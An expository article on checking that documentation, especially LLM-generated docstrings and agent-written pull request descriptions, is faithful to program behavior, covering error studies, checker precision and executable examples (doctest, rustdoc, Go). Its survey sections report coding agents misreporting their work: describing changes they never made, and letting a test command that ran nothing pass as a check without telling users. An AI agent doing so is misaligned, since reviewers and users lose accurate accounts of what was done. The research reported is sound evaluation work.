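# Checking that generated documentation is faithful to actual program behavior

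## What it means for documentation to match a program

Software documentation describes in natural language what a program does. It ranges from a one-line comment beside the code to a manual of several hundred pages, and most of its readers want to use the program without studying its source code. Language models now write much of this text. Unlike most prose, documentation describes something that anyone can run. A reader can test a manual's claim that a command deletes temporary files by running the command and checking whether the files are gone.

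Programs consist largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs (arguments) and usually return a result (the return value). A function's behavior is everything that happens when it runs, including outputs, errors and changes to data. In the programming language Python, a programmer can describe a function in a docstring, which is a piece of text placed as the function's first statement. Goodger and van Rossum (2001) ask in *PEP 257*, the conventions that Python programmers follow, that a function's docstring summarize its behavior and document its arguments, return values, side effects, exceptions and any restrictions on when to call it. A side effect is a change that outlasts the call, such as a reordered list or a deleted file. An exception is an error that the function signals, or "raises", and that stops the program unless other code handles it.

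A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares what happens with what ought to happen. The oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behavior is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, count database contents, execution time and even power consumption as observable behavior, along with printed output. Oracles are harder to obtain than inputs. Tools can generate inputs in bulk, but the right answer for each has to come from a precise description of the program or from a person who knows it, and many systems have no such description.

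A specification is a precise description of what a program should do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) orders specifications by how much of a program's behavior they define, from single input-output examples, through conditions checked while the program runs, to logical formulas that a verification tool can prove for every possible input. A docstring is often the closest thing a function has to a specification, but a machine cannot check it directly.

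### A function with a faulty docstring

The following function takes a list of numbers, `xs`, and a whole number, `k`.

```python
def mean_top(xs, k):
    """Return the mean of the k largest values in xs.

    Raises ValueError if k exceeds the length of xs.
    Does not change xs.
    """
    xs.sort(reverse=True)
    top = xs[:k]
    return sum(top) / len(top)
```

The code sorts the list in place in descending order, takes the first `k` items, and divides their sum by how many there are. The docstring contains three claims. One is that the function returns the mean of the `k` largest values, which is true for every `k` from 1 to the length of the list. For example, `mean_top([3, 1, 2], 2)` returns 2.5.

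The claim about `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an argument with an unsuitable value, is false. With the list `[3, 1, 2]` and `k` = 5, the function raises no error and returns 2.0. Python silently shortens a slice that runs past the end of a list, as documented in Python's *Built-in Exceptions*, so `xs[:k]` contains all three numbers and the function averages them.

The claim that `xs` stays unchanged is also false. After the call the list is `[3, 2, 1]`, because `sort` rearranges the list itself. Python's *Built-in Types* notes this side effect and points readers who want a new list to `sorted()`. Someone who passed in a month of temperatures in date order would lose that order and see no error.

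Finally, the docstring omits a failure case. When `k` is 0, the function selects no items, divides zero by zero and stops with a ZeroDivisionError. The omission doesn't make any sentence in the docstring false, but a caller who relies on the docstring won't expect the error.

### Text, behavior and intention

Whether the docstring or the code is at fault depends on what the author intended, which neither contains. Discussions of "correct documentation" often confuse three comparisons. Comparing the text with the program's actual behavior shows whether the text is true. Comparing the text with the intended behavior shows whether the author described the intention correctly. Comparing the actual behavior with the intended behavior shows whether the program has a bug, and doesn't involve the documentation.

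The fate of the list in `mean_top` gives these possibilities, among others:

| Docstring | Actual behavior | Author's intention | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| List unchanged | List reordered | List unchanged | In the code |
| List unchanged | List reordered | List reordered | In the docstring |
| List reordered | List reordered | List unchanged | In both |
| List reordered | List reordered | List reordered | Nowhere |

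If the author had a definite intention on a yes-or-no point like this one, and the text contradicts the program's behavior, then exactly one of them departs from that intention. Even when the text and behavior agree, both may depart from it, as in the third row.

Real code has the same ambiguity. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026), whose tool *DocPrism* uses a language model to look for contradictions between functions and their documentation, give the example of a function that counts a team's collections. According to its comment, the function returns the "highest OrderIndex + 1", but the code returns the highest index without adding 1. They do not say which is wrong, because without detailed knowledge of the project nobody can tell whether the code is missing an addition or the comment is mistaken. Inferring a specification from the program can help with such cases, but it cannot replace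 that knowledge.

Intention is hard to determine partly because people state it loosely. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, one person expects `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects `[1, 3, 4]`, which drops the repeated number entirely. The request fits both. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) formalizes the problem by treating an informal description as the set of input-output pairs that its user has in mind, and calling a formula correct if it admits exactly that set. No program can check whether the two sets are equal, because only the user knows the intended one.

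When a model takes actual behavior for intended behavior, the effects are easiest to see in the tests it writes. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in the code of 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed, then gave a language model the faulty code and had it write new tests. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, so they would fail if someone later repaired the fault. Only 2.4 to 4.8% exposed the fault. Part of this imbalance comes from the standard procedure, in which the model revises each test until it passes on the code it was given, because a test that passes on faulty code cannot expose the fault. Planted faults are also only a substitute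 for real bugs, but an earlier experiment with a different design found a similar pattern. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models of that period on code from 24 Java projects and found that the models' expected results mostly followed the code's actual behavior. The models did up to 15.4% better when the tests had names chosen by developers, presumably because a good name hints at the intended behavior.

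A model that writes a docstring from source code alone may describe a bug accurately but present it as intended behavior.

### Faithful and complete

Documentation is faithful if everything it says about behavior is true of the program as it runs. It is complete if it describes all the behavior its reader needs to know about. Documentation can have either property without the other, though the docstring of `mean_top` has neither.

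The docstring would be faithful but nearly useless if it said only "May reorder xs". *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) gives an example from practice. The function `soft_br`, in a program that converts web pages to plain text, has the docstring "Soft breaks". Nothing in the code contradicts this, but the docstring doesn't mention that the function also changes two stored settings that control how other functions later print line breaks. A reader would have to go through those other functions to find that out. Even an empty docstring is faithful, so faithfulness alone is a poor goal for a writer.

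Suppose instead that the docstring of `mean_top` correctly described the sorting, the shortened slice and the division error, but also said that `xs` may be a tuple. The docstring would be complete for someone who passes in lists, but it would not be faithful, because tuples can't be changed and have no `sort` method, so the call would fail.

Even specialists can easily overlook incompleteness. Lahiri describes a formal specification that a language model wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two collections. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both inputs and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", yet a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because it did not require the result to contain the common elements. An automatic check found the gap, and changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it.

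Completeness is the less definite of the two properties, because how much a reader needs to know is a matter of judgement. For example, `mean_top` also accepts negative numbers. With `k` = −1, Python drops the last item of the sorted list, and `[3, 1, 2]` yields 2.5. Perhaps a docstring should mention this, though it may be that nobody will ever try it. Xu and colleagues describe a function in the text-recognition program Tesseract that moves an internal marker to the start of a list before it reads a value, and they argue that its users have no reason to know. They call undocumented behavior an "under-promise" and built their tool to exclude it. Eghbali and colleagues set a much higher standard, which is that someone must be able to reimplement the function from its documentation and the surrounding code.

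Research papers often use "sound" and "complete" for related ideas, but they define the words differently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no correct behavior and complete if it rejects incorrect behavior. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* uses the terms the other way round, calling a formula sound if it admits only what is intended and complete if it admits everything intended. Eghbali and colleagues call documentation sound if it does not contradict the code, which is the closest of these definitions to "faithful".

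### What would settle a statement

Researchers have long sorted the contents of documentation by what readers look for. Maalej and Robillard list twelve kinds of knowledge, including functionality (what happens when the code runs), directives (what the user may and may not do), quality and purpose. *On Using Machine Learning to Identify Knowledge in API Reference Documentation* (Fucci, Mollaalizadehbahnemiri and Maalej, 2019) uses this list to train text classifiers. For checking documentation, it is more useful to sort the contents by the evidence needed to check them.

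| Kind of statement | Example for `mean_top` | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | `mean_top([3, 1, 2], 2)` returns 2.5 | One run |
| General rule | The result is the mean of the k largest values | One counterexample refutes it; a proof, or a run on every valid input, confirms it |
| Error condition | A k above the length raises ValueError | Runs with such a k refute it if the error fails to appear |
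| Side effect | The call leaves xs unchanged | A comparison of the list before and after the call |
| Running time | Doubling a long list a little more than doubles the time | Timed runs on lists of several lengths |
| Purpose or reason | The function sorts in place to save memory | The author, or the project's records |

Statements about errors and side effects are usually general rules too, since they cover every input of a certain kind, so whether a run reveals a false statement depends heavily on the input. For example, a run on `[3, 1, 2]` shows that the claim that `xs` stays unchanged is false, but a run on `[3, 2, 1]` doesn't, because that list is already in descending order.

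Running times vary with the machine and its other workload, so one measurement is weak evidence of how running time grows with input size. According to *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026), developers often need to know the time and memory a function uses, but official documentation barely covers it. Running the program is not enough to check claims about purposes or reasons. Someone could measure whether sorting in place saves memory in `mean_top`, but not whether the programmer chose it for that reason.

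Some sentences fit more than one row. For example, one sentence in the official description of Python's `sort` gives both a side effect (the method changes the list in place) and the reason for it (economy of space). People also disagree about how to classify documentation. Fucci and colleagues found that two doctoral students who labeled 100 pages of Python documentation with the twelve kinds of knowledge agreed on 75% of the individual labels but chose exactly the same set of labels for only 14 pages.

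### How often a checker is right

A supervision signal is a score or label used to train a model or to select among its outputs. People cannot supply enough of these signals by hand, because models already produce code faster than anyone can review it, as Lahiri points out, and can produce text about code just as fast. A program that checked docstrings could label any number of them with little effort.

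Such a checker will make mistakes of its own. Suppose that it either flags a docstring as wrong or lets it pass. The base rate, *b*, is the share of docstrings that are wrong before any checking. Recall, *r*, is the share of the wrong ones that the checker flags, and specificity, *s*, is the share of the correct ones that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and it follows from the other three. Out of all docstrings, a share *b·r* are wrong and flagged, while a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) are correct and flagged anyway. Hence

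precision = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)).

In a small experiment, Xu and colleagues labeled 52 Python functions by hand before running their tool. Their results imply that six had documentation that contradicted the code. The tool correctly flagged five of these, missed one, and raised two false alarms among the other 46, which gives *b* = 6/52, *r* = 5/6, *s* = 44/46 and a precision of 5/7, or 71%. (The published recall is also 0.71, but that does not fit the published accuracy of 94%, which allows only three mistakes.) These figures are rough, because with six faulty cases, one more miss would have lowered recall by 17 percentage points. The scoring is also lenient, since a function counts as a success if the tool finds at least one of its inconsistencies. On `mean_top`, a checker would get full credit for noticing the missing ValueError even if it overlooked the reordered list.

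High recall alone is easy to achieve. A plain prompt in the same experiment caught all six faulty cases but flagged 49 of the 52 functions, for a precision of 12%.

The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the base rate of wrong docstrings as on the checker. With recall and specificity at the values above, 95% of alarms are correct if half of all docstrings are wrong, but only 28% are correct if 2% are wrong. Xu and colleagues confirmed contradictions in 11% of the functions they sampled from 20 popular projects, which is a lower bound. The rate for docstrings written by a given model may be quite different, and it should fall as the model improves. An unchanged checker would then give more false alarms for each real error it caught.

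## How often generated documentation is wrong, and how

Few researchers have counted errors in model-written documentation by hand, because someone has to read every description next to the code. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) comes closest to a direct count. Three language models each wrote comments for the same 180 methods (functions that belong to a class) from Java projects, seeing each method's code but not its original comment. One of the researchers then compared all 540 comments with the developers' own comments, the code, and any other methods that the code called. A comment counted as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement.

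At least half of the comments generated by StarCoder, an open model, were inaccurate, compared with a third of those by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and about a fifth of those by GPT-4, the strongest model in the survey.

These figures are historical and describe an unusual sample, because the researchers picked the methods with the longest human comments, from files in which developers had fixed bugs. The labels are also uncertain. A second researcher independently labeled some of the comments, and the two then discussed their differences. The first researcher's labels matched the outcome in 87% of cases, and the remaining 13% is not much smaller than GPT-4's error rate.

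When comments contain several statements, the error rate is also higher if it is counted per comment rather than per statement. If a comment makes *n* statements and each is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the comment contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five statements per comment and a *p* of 4.4%, about a fifth of comments are inaccurate.

### Four types of error

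Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3's inaccurate comments into four types. The mildest, "hallucinating intent", covers comments that misstate how the developers meant a method to be used. For a method that sets the compression of an archive file, GPT-3 wrote that any option on a certain list was allowed. The developers' comment allowed only four of those options, a restriction that appears nowhere in the method or its class. In "hallucinating reference", the comment mentions code that doesn't exist. For example, the comment on `getOptions` mentioned an `addOption` method that the relevant classes don't have.

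"Lacking code context" covers false statements about code that the method relies on but the model was not given. For example, GPT-3 wrote that a returned object held the start and end positions of a piece of source code, but the object has no fields for them. "Code mischaracterization" covers false statements about code the model was given. One method returns NaN ("not a number") when a parameter is zero or negative, but GPT-3 wrote that it raises a MathException.

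Running the code can expose many of the errors about behavior. One call with the parameter set to −1 returns NaN, which refutes the claim about the exception. Errors about behavior were more common in the sample than invented intentions and references, and Kang and colleagues built a checker that looks for them by generating tests from the comment. No run can expose errors about intention. Kang and colleagues also consider invented references hard to check automatically, although a plain text search for `addOption` would have caught that one.

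The mix of errors has probably changed since then. Current coding agents (programs in which a model reads files, edits them and runs commands) can look up the code that a method relies on, which should prevent many errors from missing context. Mischaracterization is harder to attribute to missing context, because the model had the relevant line in its input. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorted the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and two open models, and misdescribed functionality was also the largest category there, at 35%.

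### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with a model from 2026. Existing error rates for newer models are for other kinds of text and are not directly comparable.

The closest evidence on generated documentation comes from Leith (2026). In *Between the Commits*, Leith checked what Anthropic's Claude told its user while it built a 21,000-line Python tool. Leith split the replies into single statements, collected evidence on each by rerunning code and searching the project, and had two models from competing companies judge them. About 6% of the statements of simple fact, such as how many tests had passed, were wrong. So were 9 to 10% of the explanations of how existing code worked, which are the statements most like documentation. A person reviewed 400 of the verdicts, covering all kinds of statements, and agreed with about 98% of those on facts and explanations.

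Between a fifth and a quarter of the replies contained at least one error, which is close to GPT-4's rate in 2024. The similarity is weak evidence about progress, because Leith's figures come from one project and a chat reply about a whole program is a different task from a comment on one method.

*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) reports on a model that read existing programs and listed the requirements they meet. Human reviewers found that 7 of 114 requirements (6.1%) that the model had marked as implemented were not. The error rate was 1.8% for Mattermost, a mature messaging program, and 10.3% for student work. Clean code may be easier to describe, but the reviewers may also have missed errors in Mattermost, the more complex program.

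In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a set of 15 questions about code, models invented information in their answers to 58.3% of the questions on average. OpenAI's o3, one of the best performers, did so on 10 of the 15. Grok 4 invented the least and scored best. Most of the other models that invented relatively little scored lower overall because they left out information that the answers needed, so a model can lower its error rate by writing less.

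### Descriptions of code changes

Coding agents also write documentation when they submit a pull request, a proposed change to a project with a description for reviewers. A false description can mislead reviewers about what they are approving. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that clearly didn't match the change.

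This low figure comes from a crude score, not from people reading every description. The score is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. A description that wrongly claims a fix handles empty lists could still score well if the right files had changed.

Gong and colleagues tested the score on 600 pull requests that they had labeled by hand. Its precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.55, so about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed nearly half of those that were. These figures would put the true share at 1.7% × 0.74 / 0.55, or about 2.3%, but it is probably higher. The hand-labeled sample drew on every range of the score, so it likely contained a far larger proportion of low-scoring pull requests than the full collection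 does, which would inflate the measured recall. The estimate also leaves out partly wrong descriptions, which were counted as matches.

Two of the researchers classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. These percentages cover only mismatched descriptions from a sample rich in suspicious cases, so they don't indicate how common each error is among pull requests in general.

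The rate of clear mismatches differed about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Clear mismatches | Accepted when mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

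Some of these cells rest on very few cases. Claude Code had two mismatched pull requests, and reviewers accepted one.

Overall, reviewers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues still found an association after controlling for the agent, the task and the size of the change. But much of the raw gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches. Reviewers accepted only about eight of them. Without Copilot, the figures in the table imply acceptance rates of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the others.

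It's also unclear whether reviewers rejected these pull requests because of the false text. In 74% of the hand-coded Copilot cases, the text described changes that the agent had not made. Some of those pull requests may have contained no finished work, and a reviewer would reject an empty pull request even if its description were accurate. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a change isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

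### Code changes that leave the documentation alone

Documentation can also become wrong after it is written, when the code changes and the text isn't updated. This is called documentation drift. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, looked for it in 29,669 agent pull requests that changed code. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed no documentation files.

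The authors call this drift but treat it as a proxy. They recorded which files changed and did not compare any text with any code, so the 63.2% does not measure how many statements were false. Many changes, such as reorganizing a function without altering its behavior, need no new documentation. Agents skipped documentation more often in such restructuring work (77.5%) than when they added features (55.2%). The method also covers only separate documentation files, so a pull request still counted as undocumented if the agent updated a docstring inside a code file. An unrelated edit to a list of recent changes, however, was enough for a pull request to count as documented.

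There is also no human baseline, because the dataset, AIDev, lacks file-level detail for people's pull requests. The data end on 4 August 2025, and about two thirds of the pull requests came from Codex. The rates therefore describe an earlier generation of agents, mostly Codex. Gong and colleagues drew their pull requests from the same dataset.

An agent can describe its own change accurately and still leave the documentation out of date. Devin, for example, had the lowest rate of mismatched descriptions but the highest rate of code changes without documentation changes, at 72.8%.

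De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also found that 15.3% of the code files that an agent changed without touching documentation received a bug fix within 30 days, compared with 14.1% of those changed along with documentation. The difference is small and may have other causes, such as the type of task. The gap in later upkeep was larger. Within 90 days, a later pull request changed both the file and some documentation for 24% of the files first changed without documentation and 48% of those changed with it. Part of this gap reflects project-wide habits, but an association remained when the researchers compared files within the same project.

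### What wrong documentation does to its readers

Kang and colleagues describe how a false comment can cause a bug. A programmer reads that a method raises an exception for a zero input and writes code to handle that exception. The method never raises it, so the handler never runs and the program continues with different logic. In an experiment reported in *Can Developers Prompt?* (2024), participants answered questions about code before and after generating documentation for it. The documentation helped inexperienced developers understand the code, but it had mixed effects on professionals and sometimes confused them.

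Models also read documentation, and wrong documentation can mislead them more than missing documentation does. In an early experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write tests for 164 short Python functions. A test passed only if the model had correctly predicted what the function would do. Without comments, 44.7% of GPT-3.5's tests and 78.5% of GPT-4's passed. With a comment from a different function, 22.1% and 68.1% passed. Correct comments made no significant difference. However, a comment that belongs to another function is a much cruder error than most models would make.

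In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested errors closer to the code. They removed all comments from short programs, inserted new ones that contradicted the code, and asked 17 models to predict the output. Accuracy was on average 13 percentage points lower than on the same programs without comments. False messages in print statements lowered accuracy about as much. The models were from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer without working through the program step by step. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

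A comment that accurately describes faulty code can also mislead. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments helped models repair bugs, but comments generated from the faulty code left every model's performance the same or slightly worse, because they presented the bug as intended behavior.

The newest test, from November 2026, shows a milder kind of harm. Many projects contain an instruction file that gives coding agents guidance, such as which command runs the tests. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three real projects whose file gave an outdated location. They had two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, fix 22 bugs with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed.

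The agents fixed the bug in nearly all of the 732 runs, regardless of what the file contained. The outdated line affected their behavior only when the task led them to it. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but they never went to the outdated location in the project where no task required it. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command) in a typical run when the test command was outdated or missing, compared with 5.8 when it was correct. This difference is an exploratory result and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

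A more serious problem, which a success rate would not show, is that the system reported success when the outdated command had run no tests. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, but the agents passed its output through a second command to shorten it, which hid the failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. Agents usually noticed and found the right folder within a few calls, but they rarely told the user about the outdated line and never corrected the file.

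The agents recovered because an agent soon notices when a folder is missing. It gets no such signal when text about how to write code is wrong. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better of two ways to write code in every case when the project's written standard recommended it, in 33% of cases when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse one. A false sentence about what code does is probably harder to notice than a missing folder but easier to notice than bad advice, since it causes no error until someone runs the code on an input for which the sentence is false.

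Agents don't seem to look for such inputs. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents and found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against its documentation. In the three actions after consulting a document, agents were only about a quarter as likely to run tests as at other times. Part of this difference is due to timing, since agents do much of their reading before they have anything to test, but Gao and Chen still found the association after adjusting for the stage of the work.

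## Running the documentation's own examples

Many docstrings contain examples that show a call and its result. An example of this kind already has the two things a test needs, an input and an expected output, so a program can check it without interpreting any prose. Python's standard library includes a module for this called doctest, and programmers call the examples doctests too. Here is the docstring of `mean_top` with one added:

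```python
def mean_top(xs, k):
    """Return the mean of the k largest values in xs.

    Raises ValueError if k exceeds the length of xs.
    Does not change xs.

    >>> mean_top([3, 1, 2], 2)
    2.5
    """
```

According to the Python documentation's *doctest* page, the module works as follows:

1. It searches the docstrings in a file for lines that start with `>>>`, the prompt Python displays when someone types commands interactively.
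2. It runs the commands in each docstring in order. A command can use names that earlier commands in the same docstring defined, but not names from other docstrings.
3. It compares what each command prints with the text below the command, up to the next prompt or blank line. A single differing character counts as a failure.
4. It reports the expected and actual output of every failed example. If all examples pass, it prints nothing.

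A file without any examples also produces no output, so a lack of output is weak evidence on its own. The module does return the number of examples it ran.

The example in `mean_top` passes, because the mean of 3 and 2 is 2.5. The sentences about ValueError and about `xs` are still false. The function does reorder the list here, but the list has no name, so nothing can display it after the call. A longer example fixes that:

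```python
>>> xs = [3, 1, 2]
>>> mean_top(xs, 2)
2.5
>>> xs
[3, 1, 2]
```

Now doctest reports a failure, with `[3, 1, 2]` expected and `[3, 2, 1]` received. The false sentence about ValueError needs a separate example, with `k` = 5 and the expected error message below the call. The function would print 2.0 instead. Doctest doesn't link sentences to examples, so whoever writes these examples must already have the two sentences in mind. Deriving tests from the sentences is harder.

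### Rust and Go

The programming language Rust has a tool, rustdoc, that extracts code examples from documentation, compiles them (which checks names and types) and runs them. According to the *Documentation tests* chapter of Rust's documentation, an example passes if it compiles and runs without a "panic", Rust's term for a program stopping on an error. Rustdoc doesn't check printed output, so an author who wants to check a result has to write an assertion, a line that causes a panic if two values differ. Without one, an example can pass even if a comment beside it gives the wrong result.

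Rust authors can also hide lines of an example by starting them with `#`. This keeps setup code out of the way, but the visible lines may not compile if copied alone. Authors can also mark an example as one that must fail to compile, which can check a statement such as "this type doesn't accept negative numbers", though a typo in the example would make the check pass too.

In Go, an example function can end with a comment that starts with "Output:". According to the Go documentation, the test command captures what the function prints and compares it with the comment, ignoring leading and trailing spaces. Gerrand demonstrates this in *Testable Examples in Go* (2015) with a function that reverses "hello". The example passes with "olleh" in the comment and fails with "golly". If the comment is missing, Go compiles the example but doesn't run it. Gerrand writes that executable documentation is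 guaranteed not to go out of date as a package changes, but that guarantee covers at most the code and its printed output, not the surrounding text.

Go's documentation currently leaves out example functions that take arguments or return results, because the test command has no values to pass to them. On 8 July 2026, the Go project accepted a proposal to display them, but the change had no release date that month. *Accepted proposal* (2026), a blog post, explains that Go will compile these examples but never run them, and that adding an output comment to one will cause an error. Developers can still check such an example by calling it from an ordinary test.

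### Output that changes between runs

Exact comparison causes false alarms when correct output varies. Each of the usual workarounds makes the check less strict:

| What varies | Usual workaround | Errors that can now pass |
|---|---|---|
| Order of items in a set | Sort the items before printing them, or use "Unordered output:" in Go | Items in the wrong order |
| Last digits of a decimal number | Round the result | Small errors in the calculation |
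| Dates and memory addresses | Put `...` in the expected output to match any text | Any wrong value in that place |
| Access to a network | Skip the example in Python; compile it without running it in Rust or Go | Any wrong result and, in Python, code that cannot run at all |

If the last command in the longer `mean_top` example used `sorted(xs)` to get a stable output, the result would be `[1, 2, 3]` whether or not the function had reordered the list. The example could then no longer detect reordering.

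Rounding an example's results is often unavoidable, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6, so a harmless change in the order of addition can make an example fail. The Python documentation suggests rounding, or choosing numbers such as 0.75 that a computer can store exactly, which keeps the comparison strict.

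The PyMOTW tutorial *doctest* recommends the `...` pattern for values that change unpredictably and don't matter to the test. The pattern can match an empty string or several lines, so an example that expects "Report created on ..." would pass with a date in 1970 or with no date. If a function accepts the date as an argument, the author can pass a fixed date and compare the whole line, but this leaves the function's use of the real clock unchecked.

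When an example needs network access, compiling it without running it is a useful compromise. This catches calls to functions that no longer exist and arguments of the wrong type, but not a wrong description of what the server sends back.

### How often published examples fail

The large counts of broken examples date from 2021 or earlier. *Gistable* (2018) tested Python code shared on the code-hosting site GitHub, and only 24.4% of it ran. Hossain, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2019), in *Executability of Python Snippets in Stack Overflow*, got 27.9% of the snippets from that question-and-answer site to run after minor adjustments. The count most relevant to documentation comes from *What makes a good Node.js package?* (2021), which installed JavaScript packages and ran the examples in each package's README, the introductory file that users usually see first. Of 220,324 examples, 15.2% ran without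 an error.

Many of the README examples were fragments that relied on code the reader was supposed to have already, and the researchers ran them in an otherwise empty package, so these figures don't mean that 85% of the examples were wrong. In *Gistable*, 52.4% of the programs stopped because Python could not load another package they needed. An example that runs can still print something different from what its author promised, and a check for errors alone would miss that.

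Recent evidence is thinner. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of functions and their documentation, contains no executable examples after filtering. The stated reason is that most examples in the collected documentation were incomplete, outdated or incorrect. This explains why the dataset lacks examples but does not give a failure rate.

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,267 documentation changes written by coding agents for open-source projects. The most common fault, found in 45.5% of the changes, was leaving out something readers need to complete their task. Technical inaccuracies came next, at 36.6%. For example, one agent wrote that a default setting in the deployment tool Helm applies to both new installations and upgrades, but releases from the previous version keep their old setting.

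The researchers checked commands and examples against the available evidence instead of running them, so the audit can't show how many would fail. Two of them also work for a company that builds documentation agents. Running the examples would not have caught the Helm error, because it was in a sentence, not an example.

Running examples can also miss errors in READMEs, manuals and installation guides. In *READU*, Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026) searched 6,000 recent changes to six popular projects, including Linux, for errors they had introduced into such documents. They confirmed 244 errors and note that there is often no test that can be run to detect such errors. For example, the documentation of Spring Boot, a Java framework, listed common login services that work with it but left out X (formerly Twitter). The documentation's examples could all run correctly despite this omission.

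### Pasted outputs

The Python documentation recommends copying an interactive session, including its output, into the docstring. A language model with access to a computer can do this by writing a call, running it and pasting the result below. Doctest then compares the program's output with an earlier copy of the same output, so the example passes the first time whatever the program does, unless the output varies between runs.

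With `mean_top`, such a tool would produce this:

```python
>>> xs = [3, 1, 2]
>>> mean_top(xs, 2)
2.5
>>> xs
[3, 2, 1]
```

The example passes even though it contradicts the sentence directly above it, "Does not change xs." This has some value because a careful reader can now see the contradiction. But the pass is not evidence that the sentence is true or that the author wanted the list reordered.

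Pasted output becomes informative when the code changes. Suppose the docstring also shows that `mean_top([3, 1, 2], 5)` returns 2.0, and a programmer later makes the function divide by `k` instead of by the number of items it found. The call now returns 1.2, so the example fails and the programmer learns that the documentation needs attention. According to the Python page, examples break amazingly often after changes that seemed harmless.

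A failure of this kind shows only that behavior has changed, perhaps for the better. If the programmer repairs `mean_top` so that it sorts a copy of the list, the example with the pasted `[3, 2, 1]` fails because of the repair. Charoosaei and colleagues had a model write tests for faulty code, and those tests had the same weakness.

An example is a stronger check if its writer records the expected output before running the code. A writer who trusted the docstring would predict `[3, 1, 2]`, and the actual output would be different. The prediction may also be wrong because of an arithmetic mistake, so someone has to find out whether the prediction, the text or the code is at fault. An agent that resolves every mismatch by pasting in the actual output loses this evidence of a possible error. The finished docstring looks the same whether the agent predicted the output or pasted it in, so readers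 can judge how strong a check a passing example provides only if they have a record of how the agent wrote it.

### One template for the sentence and the test

Since doctest doesn't connect examples to sentences, another approach is to generate both from the same facts. Nassif, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Generating Unit Tests for Documentation*, built a tool called DScribe that does this for the programming language Java. A developer first writes a template with two parts, a sentence and a test, which share placeholders. In simplified form, a template for errors looks like this:

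| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Sentence | *method* will throw an exception of type *exception* if the argument is *argument*. |
| Test | Call *method* with *argument* and check that it throws *exception*. |

To document a method, the developer supplies its name and the missing values. DScribe inserts the sentence into the method's documentation, tags it as generated, and puts the test in a separate file. When the code changes and the test fails, the developer corrects the values once and DScribe regenerates both the sentence and the test.

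A template for `mean_top` could produce both the sentence about ValueError and a test that calls the function with `k` = 5. The test would fail, exposing the error. However, it tries only one of the values the sentence covers, which are all `k` greater than the length of the list. DScribe also can't check that a template's sentence and test mean the same thing, because the sentence is free text. Someone still has to check this, but only once per template instead of once per method.

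Nassif and colleagues evaluated the idea on 11 classes from Apache Commons IO, a widely used Java library for working with files. They collected 835 facts from the code, tests and documentation about which errors the classes' methods throw and when. The library had no test for 82% of these facts, and 85% were missing from at least one of the three sources. Of the 590 facts in the documentation, only 10 (1.7%) did not match the code, so the documentation was much more often incomplete than unfaithful.

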